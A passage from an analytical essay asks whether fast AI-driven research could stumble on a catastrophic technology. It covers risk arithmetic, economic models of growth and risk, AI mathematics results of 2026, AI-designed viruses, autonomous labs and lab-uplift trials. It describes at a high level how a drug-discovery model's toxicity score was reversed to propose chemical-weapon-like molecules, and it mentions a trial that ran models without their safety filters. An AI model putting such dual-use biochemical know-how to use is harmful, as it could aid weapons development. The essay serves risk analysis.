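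He also thinks alignment research makes the danger arrive sooner. The alignment technique of training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product. That success helped start an expensive race to build more powerful systems.

Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety. Cities rely on building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes to keep from burning down, rather than on matches that can't start the wrong fires. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He wants a similar effort to make the outside world harder to harm, and points out that companies have little reason to pay for it. Markets are good at supplying safety when a fault harms customers quickly and visibly, as in air travel, but much worse when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on strangers. The harm from a hidden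 flaw in a popular product could easily be both delayed and borne by strangers.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *ASI existential risk* replied that defences of this kind only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could do better than any human institution and provide a stable solution. Nielsen's postscript to the essay contains the partial answer that, unless one organisation used its aligned system to dominate everyone else, others would build their own systems and use them to pursue conflicting aims.

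Alignment would still prevent some accidents. A system that properly understood what the officials wanted from their cooling scheme would have rejected a particle that nobody could remove. Alignment would not have helped with the hull coating, because neither the system nor its owners knew about the plankton. Nielsen is right that a system cannot discover an unknown property of a new material just by being obedient, but he gives too little credit to systems that would recognise a danger and report it.

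### Does speed raise the total risk?

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the effects of speed and carelessness. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that each major new technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining civilisation, independently of the others, and that 200 of them lie ahead. The chance that at least one causes ruin is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18 per cent

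This formula doesn't include time, so faster discovery alone would bring a catastrophe forward without changing the total risk. If the 200 technologies take a century to arrive, the risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. If AI delivers them within a decade, the risk is about 2 per cent a year for a tenth as long. The total is 18 per cent in both cases.

Now suppose that haste doubles the chance of ruin per technology to 0.2 per cent, because people have less time to test each one or prepare for it. The total risk rises to about 33 per cent. If better testing instead halved the original chance, the total would fall to about 10 per cent, however quickly the technologies arrived.

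Haste could plausibly make scrutiny worse. The warning about mirror life came from a large team of specialists who had years to do the work. Repeating that effort for twenty technologies a year would need far more experts, unless AI systems did much of the checking. Developers might also choose not to check. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that market structure, resources and institutions affect how developers divide their effort between speed and safety, so the risk from very capable AI depends on these factors as well as on technical ones.

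The calculation also depends on the period it covers. If AI delivers 200 technologies in ten years and invention then continues at the same pace, there will be 2,000 technologies by the end of the century and a total risk of about 86 per cent. Over the next ten years alone, the risk is about 2 per cent at the slow pace and 18 per cent at the fast one. Faster invention leaves the total risk unchanged only if the same technologies would eventually have been invented anyway.

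Bostrom seems to assume that continued research will eventually find any "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nielsen disagrees. He thinks the number of possible technologies grows so quickly that humanity will never invent most of them, and that our institutions influence which ones we do invent. If he is right, a large burst of automated research might find a black ball that slower researchers would never have found.

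### The case that faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model to argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. They first consider dangers that come from possessing technologies, such as a world full of nuclear weapons. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is:

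S = e^(−∫δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future time. A civilisation that moves through a dangerous level twice as fast spends half as long there, and so adds half as much risk. If later technology eventually makes the world safe enough, the total is finite and going faster reduces it. If the world never becomes safe enough, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Going faster doesn't reduce the chance of survival in either case, whereas stopping at a dangerous level would make catastrophe certain in the end. They add that going back would not help much either, because a world returned to its 1924 state might be safer at first but would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

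They expect later technology to be safer because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to richer people, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. If the value of an extra dollar falls fast enough, the best policy makes the hazard rise for a while and then fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves that economists draw for pollution and income. In one simulation, the current hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

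This result doesn't transfer easily to accidental invention. A hidden hazard that strikes when someone first makes or uses a technology comes from the act of developing it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this "transition risk" separately. They find that the effect of acceleration is then ambiguous. In their model, the hazard rate grows with the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. Since each step takes less time at a faster pace, the risk per step, with technology and policy held fixed, is:

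risk per step ∝ pace^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, the pace of progress does not affect the total risk, as in the first urn calculation. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer. The example in which progress became ten times faster and the risk per technology doubled corresponds to a ζ of about 1.3. If ζ were 2, the same speed-up would raise the risk per technology from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the total over 200 technologies to about 87 per cent. The disagreement about speed is largely about the value of ζ, and there are too few historical cases to estimate it.

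Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that their simplest result assumes a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Their example of an unbalanced one is very close to Nielsen's worry about slow institutions. In it, the hazard is technology multiplied by a second factor that falls as safety policy improves. This factor shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k with k below 1, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If an acceleration pushes k above 1, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

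Their more hopeful results rely on a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world. In an online discussion of an early version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that countries, however rich they become, spend money on weapons and dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. In a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but it gives little guidance on whether making research ten times faster would exceed the safest rate.

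### Could AI speed up defence as well?

AI could help with protection as well as discovery. It might detect new diseases earlier, design vaccines and test new materials for harms that no human team would have time to check. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that a defence arrives before the danger or soon after it. Even people who believe that someone will eventually invent everything can accept this, because the order of invention still matters.

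Nielsen considers this the best reply to his own argument. Humanity has usually let people innovate and then dealt with problems as they appeared, and he thinks there are thousands of successes for every failure such as leaded petrol. He mentions two speculative defences against biological threats: a wearable device that would detect dangers in the environment and adjust the immune system in response, and ordinary buildings made much safer against airborne disease. But he fears that superintelligence could create problems faster than society can respond to them.

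The main difficulty with hidden hazards is knowing what to defend against. Foreseeing the harm from CFCs would have meant examining what happens to a very stable gas over several decades, and an AI system with broad knowledge of chemistry and the atmosphere might well do that sooner than people in the 1920s did. This benefit depends on someone using AI to look for unexpected harms, and companies have more reason to use it to find products.

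### Nobody has found a black ball

The simplest objection is that such a technology may not exist. Nielsen says that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. He lists candidates, including mirror bacteria and easily made nuclear weapons, but none meets the definition yet.

He offers three reasons why convincing evidence is hard to produce. Any path to disaster that people can already describe didn't need superhuman intelligence to find. A very strong argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. And the most persuasive evidence would be a detailed description of how to cause a catastrophe, which responsible people are reluctant to write. These are fair points, but they make the claim very hard to test, because someone who wrongly believed in black balls could give the same explanations.

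Humanity's technological record is too short to settle how likely a new technology is to ruin civilisation, and the urn calculation depends heavily on that probability. If the chance of ruin per technology were 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the total risk from the next 200 technologies would be 0.2 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

Nielsen observes that people's opinions on this tend to follow their training. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much power may be hidden in matter. But he also cites William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry and who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can miss a possibility, but we can't infer from it how many remain. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, not simply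 whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could not have threatened humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and he believes biotechnology is now putting world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups.

### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world and sees only limited promise in two of them. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and so damaging that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would hardly help where a single determined person could cause disaster. He sees more promise in extremely effective policing, to stop individuals and small groups, and in global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

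To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He argues that a government might need such a system before a danger appears, because a scientific paper and a clever blog post could leave only days or hours to react.

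Bostrom accepts that both remedies are dangerous. Despots could use the surveillance to crush opposition, and ordinary people might become timid and conventional if they thought someone was recording everything they said. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that another way was possible. Even a system kept on standby would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The newsletter post *AI acceleration* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's version of this fear, a "world in chains" in which a global regime keeps control forever. Ord groups that outcome with extinction because it would permanently end humanity's potential. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth these risks.

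Nielsen agrees that surveillance has been important to fire, aviation and nuclear safety. He would like surveillance systems whose technical design protects the people being observed, so that nobody has to trust the authorities. He mentions methods that could let inspectors verify a nuclear warhead without learning its secrets, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to apply this approach to society as a whole.

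These remedies are also poorly suited to preventing accidents. Cameras around people's necks might catch someone planning an attack, but they would record nothing suspicious if a company's staff didn't know their product had a dangerous flaw. By Bostrom's definition, the people in a Type 0 disaster would have gone ahead even if they had been cooperating perfectly, so a world government might have approved the project. More careful testing by whoever first develops the technology would help more. Bostrom warns that even this works only if less careful people don't rush in afterwards with the same technology, and stopping them would again require some of the global governance whose dangers he describes.

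## Can AI systems invent new things without human direction?

An AI system can stumble on a catastrophic technology only if it can find things that nobody has found before. AI companies announced hundreds of discoveries in 2026, but the AI's share of the work varied widely. To sort these claims, it helps to ask who chose the problem, whether the result was new, and who checked it.

Choosing a problem is a large part of research, and a person who asks an AI system to prove a famous conjecture has already decided what is worth knowing. AI models learn from enormous amounts of published work, so they can return a forgotten result that looks like a discovery. A result may be false if no one has checked it. Checking also matters for safety because a person who tests a new result is well placed to notice if it is dangerous.

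### Hundreds of proofs in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as new results on open problems, questions that mathematicians have posed but not answered. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, less than six weeks earlier, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

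People seem to have chosen most of the problems. OpenAI's staff put together new test sets of unsolved research problems because its earlier models had learned to solve secondary-school competition questions, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on the New York Times. They gave the new model about 4,000 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the prompt, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution".

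OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If that is right, the model got from the question to the proof without further human direction, which makes it autonomous in the sense used here. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten of the results.

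The model may also have chosen some of the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed certain questions itself, because these were so specialised or so contrary to expert belief that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If so, this would be the clearest known case of an AI system setting its own research agenda. But OpenAI could also have collected obscure questions from published papers, and nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

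People decided what to publish. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts contain the results that OpenAI judged significant enough. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. That is about 234 full solutions from 4,000 attempts, or roughly 6 per cent. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too, because they would show what the model cannot do.

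Six per cent is still remarkable for problems of this kind. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results would deserve a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

### Old ideas in new proofs

OpenAI has mistaken old results for new ones before. In October 2025, one of its managers announced that an earlier model, GPT-5, had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

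Later disputes have been about where the ideas came from. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denied. Buckmaster has also said it is unclear whether mathematicians who use OpenAI's models have unknowingly given the models useful information.

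A result from 26 October has a better-documented history. OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof extends techniques the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. Witten sees no such starting point for the second half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

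His remark suggests that the model supplied a huge amount of skilled labour, and perhaps less inspiration. But an AI system that can only extend old ideas could still reach a dangerous technology by accident if someone has already published the ideas it needs. Midgley's team, for example, invented CFC refrigerants by searching methodically among known kinds of chemical.

AI systems also show signs of producing their own methods. Many of the computer science results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late November share a new mathematical framework, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). One of the results confirms a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. The two companies proved it independently and published their proofs on the same day.

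### Proofs that nobody fully understands

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months or years. OpenAI relied heavily on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. About 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof.

The rest were less certain. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of an error with a plus or minus sign and corrected fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant,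 and only one had a Lean proof.

Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other mathematicians were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

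A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than an unchecked manuscript, but it establishes only the exact statement written in Lean. If that statement differs from the original problem, the computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the October statements matched the original problems. In the Navier–Stokes result, for example, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

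Five physicists convened by OpenAI examined the Yang–Mills proof. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, addressed the right problem, and they accepted the result on 10 November. But they said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page explanation. People can have good reason to believe a discovery is correct while knowing little about what else follows from it.

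Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian report of a New Scientist article of 4 December, describes one of the manuscripts, a proof about how large certain electronic logic circuits must be. After OpenAI published it, outside researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that it also solved a harder problem, which nobody had set as the model's main task. The report is second-hand and gives few details. If it is accurate, an AI system produced an important result that was not its goal, and its developers published it without noticing. The result was harmless, but the hypothetical hull coating went unnoticed in the same way.

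### Every model on the same 68 problems

OpenAI chose its own problems and conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set up a more controlled test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and he chose 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days, and had to write its answer in Lean.

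This arrangement answers the three questions unusually well. A mathematician chose the problems. Nobody knew a solution to any of them, and the models had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checked each proof against a trusted statement of the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had translated into Lean.

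*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other leading models solved none of the problems.

Requiring proofs in Lean may hide some of a model's ability. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in the year, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

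Epoch AI also reran Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups. It eventually solved 5 of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution including failures. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four. It made 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems and never succeeded.

Some discoveries seem to be reliably within a given model's reach, which matters for the accidental argument because several organisations using the same model could make the same discovery. The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day suggest that this can happen even with different models. A laboratory that found something dangerous and kept quiet might only delay its rediscovery, as Szilard's silence would have done in Bostrom's story.

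The results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release. One model's low score in September was a poor guide to what the best unreleased model could do a few weeks later.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a system can try an idea, check it on a computer and start again at almost no cost. An inventor of materials or medicines has to make and test each one. Most of these proofs have no practical use yet. Faster algorithms are the exceptions most likely to matter soon, because a company can turn them into software without building a factory. OpenAI's November results included faster methods for two operations that computers perform constantly, but the methods' practical value depends on how well they run on real machines.

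### A virus and an enzyme

In biology, people have been much more involved. In a September 2025 preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They used genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text and can then produce new sequences.

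The researchers tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 (about 5 per cent) produced working viruses that infected bacteria. Some of the 16 differed substantially from any virus known in nature.

But people had narrowed the search at every stage. They picked a small, well-studied virus as a starting point and trained the model further on its relatives. They decided which bacteria the new viruses should infect, set the rules for choosing among the candidates, and carried out the laboratory work. The developers of the underlying models had also left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. The AI produced genomes that no person had specified, but the researchers had asked for a working virus and got one. (Whether AI can help with the physical work is a separate question.)

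The origin of a second discovery is in dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped.

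But if the Copenhagen group is right, people had already chosen the subject and found much of the answer. Buckmaster raised a similar concern about Navier–Stokes. Scientists now discuss unpublished work with AI models every day, so it is becoming harder to establish that a model reached an idea by itself. Counting the enzyme system as an example of AI originating something would be a mistake.

### AI systems that work on AI

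AI research is the field where AI companies have the strongest reason to automate discovery. Faster AI research could also lead to systems better at every other kind of invention. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

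People still supervised all of that work, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any of the parts that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so an outside assessor might put the figure higher or lower. But a small bias in the ratings would not easily explain an increase from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more independent test by giving AI agents the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The original authors reviewed both results and rejected them. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome.

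Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models have also appeared since July. Even so, the study found that the agents could carry out a programme of experiments but could not turn it into research that specialists would accept. An overall success rate would not separate these two abilities.

An agent with excellent engineering skills and poor judgement could build something that works but misunderstand what it has built, which is the kind of accident the argument is concerned with. Poor judgement makes the agent less likely to discover something useful, but also less likely to recognise a dangerous discovery.

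### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

The best-known example of AI proposing dangerous inventions is older than all of these. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies could be misused. The researchers had never seriously considered the question, so they tested how their own software could be misused.

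The software proposes molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points if it seems likely to work as a medicine and loses points if it seems likely to be poisonous. For the experiment, the researchers reversed the toxicity part of the score, so that molecules gained points for seeming poisonous. In less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known ones.

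The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would have been as poisonous as predicted. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone could manufacture or use the substance. The 40,000 figure is therefore a count of computer predictions and is weak evidence of how many new weapons are possible.

The experiment still shows that harmful designs can be very close to useful ones. A company that wants to avoid making toxic medicines needs software that can recognise toxicity, and the same knowledge can guide a search for poisons. The researchers only had to change how the software scored designs, without a new theory or a more powerful computer.

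This case doesn't show that AI originated a hazard, because people asked the software for toxic molecules. With its normal scoring, the software would have avoided every danger it could predict. The nearest accidental version would be a programming mistake that reversed the score. Such a mistake is easy to imagine, as the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn proofs suggests. But for the mistake to create a hazard, a chemist would still have to choose one of the molecules and make it before anyone noticed the error.

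Hazards that the software doesn't score at all are a more serious concern. A drug-discovery system that scored toxicity only for humans would not penalize a molecule like the one in the hull coating for its harm to other species. The 2022 experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers were looking for a property they already knew how to predict.

### The part that people still supply

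As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, people set the goal in nearly all of these cases. A research round-up from Anthropic (2026) discusses First Proof, a test built from research questions whose answers only a few people knew. Its designers observed that most research consists of working out what to ask, which a test with ready-made questions leaves out. Most mathematicians who use AI seem to treat it as an assistant. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, but only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

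The argument about accidental invention does not require AI systems to choose their own questions, so the fact that people still choose them is less reassuring than many think. In the hull-coating example, people set the problem and the answer was dangerous. Such an accident requires only an AI system that can find a new answer that works, and AI systems can plainly do this in mathematics.

AI systems have shown much less ability to invent physical things without human direction. About one in twenty of the virus designs worked, and experts had first narrowed the search to relatives of a single well-understood virus. A technology that could ruin civilisation would probably be less similar to anything in the training data, which would make predictions less reliable and require more experiments. But it could also be a modest variation on something familiar, as CFCs were, and the evidence so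 far cannot rule that out.

People also judge which results matter and whether to trust them. This gives more protection, because someone who studies a discovery may notice a danger that the system missed. This judgement is also the human contribution under the most strain. OpenAI had to provide a roughly 40-page guide to its October release, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of summaries overwhelming. OpenAI published the results even though the independent group of mathematicians that advises the company had said a week earlier that it did not endorse testing unreleased models on difficult research problems.

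AI systems can therefore already find new answers, mostly to questions that people have asked and in a subject where checking answers takes little effort. None of the discoveries described here is a dangerous technology that nobody wanted. The second premise, that AI research would reach a catastrophic technology, is more plausible than it was a year ago, but it still depends on whether such technologies exist and whether the questions people are likely to ask could lead to them.

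## Could an AI system turn a dangerous design into a physical object?

The fourth premise is that someone could make the dangerous invention on a large enough scale to matter. A mathematical proof is finished once a computer has checked it, but someone still has to make a material or an organism from its design. Many designs fail at this stage, as most of the AI-designed bacteriophages did.

### From a design to a product in use

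A design normally has to pass through six steps before it can affect the wider world.

| Step | Who or what acts today | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | Staff place orders, sometimes with help from software | A supplier refuses the order, or a manager refuses to pay |
| Manufacture | Technicians, with robots for routine work | Nobody has the skill, or the equipment can't make the design |
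| Testing | Technicians and instruments, with software to analyse results | The product fails, or a test reveals the danger |
| Correcting failures | Scientists, increasingly with advice from AI | The team can't find the cause, or runs out of money |
| Scaling up | Engineers, factories and contractors | The process fails in large batches, or a regulator objects |
| Release | Managers approve the product and customers use it | Someone withholds approval, or nobody buys it |

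Scaling up is a separate problem from making the first sample. A chemical reaction that stays at a safe temperature in a flask can overheat in a tank, because the volume of liquid grows faster than the surface through which heat escapes. Larger quantities are also more heavily regulated. In the European Union, for example, a company generally has to register a chemical before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year.

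Living things are different because they copy themselves. A mirror bacterium that could survive outdoors would need no factory, and the escape of a single sample could replace the last two steps.

These obstacles are much weaker against an accident than against an attack. A terrorist has to get past suppliers, colleagues and inspectors without revealing the purpose of the work, while the hypothetical shipping company has nothing to hide. It has laboratories, regular suppliers and trained staff who want the hull coating to succeed, so its AI system doesn't need to manufacture anything itself. In such an accident, the physical steps protect the world mainly by taking time and giving people a chance to notice the danger.

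### The skill that instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions do not convey. A cook can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin a sauce, and laboratory work is similar. A biologist learns by practice how to keep a sample uncontaminated, or how to spot unhealthy cells at a glance under a microscope.

AI models have been very good at the written part of laboratory work for some time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those who used only the internet.

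*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which tested whether such help carries over to real experiments. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

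The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

People with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the results are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than doubling it.

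Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. That fits the idea that tacit knowledge was the barrier. But more than half the people without AI completed the cell-growing task, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Assembling DNA was much harder, and it required a lot of analysis on paper.

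Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. For example, they recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while 2026 models got both right. If poor advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result is partly out of date, but only a new trial could show how much better novices would do now.

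The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people in either group finished it that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The UK AI Security Institute reports more success in its internal studies, where novices with AI could complete hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that novices who used the AI more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link. The institute has published few details, and its heavier users may simply have been more determined.

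Hong and colleagues left out two things that matter for turning a design into a physical object. The laboratory already had the equipment and materials, so nobody had to obtain them. The participants also did everything by hand, so the trial cannot show what an AI system connected to robots could do.

The trial is also limited as evidence about accidents. It tested whether AI can replace professional skill, which matters a great deal if the worry is an amateur making a weapon, but a company that follows its AI system's suggestions already has professionals.

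### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle of six steps. The software records what is known so far, chooses the next experiments and translates them into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiments, instruments measure the results, and the software updates its model before starting again.

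In a well-documented recent example, OpenAI's model GPT-5 was connected to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The aim was to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. This method requires a mixture of many ingredients whose effects on one another are hard to predict.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* explains how each round worked. GPT-5 wrote a large batch of recipes. A separate program checked that they made scientific sense and that the equipment could run them. Robots then mixed the ingredients on plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells, kept the plates at the right temperature and measured how much protein each well produced. GPT-5 then analysed the measurements, proposed explanations and wrote the next batch.

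The system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six rounds over six months. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the previous record of $698.

People still had to prepare the ingredients, load and unload the machines, and monitor the system. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, adds that they chose the problem and set the limits within which GPT-5 could work. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data-analysis tools and a paper by the scientists who held the previous record. But the team switched to better DNA and a better cell extract at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

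The automatic check would have done little to prevent an accidental discovery. It could reject a recipe that made no sense or that the robots couldn't mix, but a recipe with an unknown danger would pass. The risk in this experiment was tiny because the system was adjusting the ingredients for a familiar, harmless protein.

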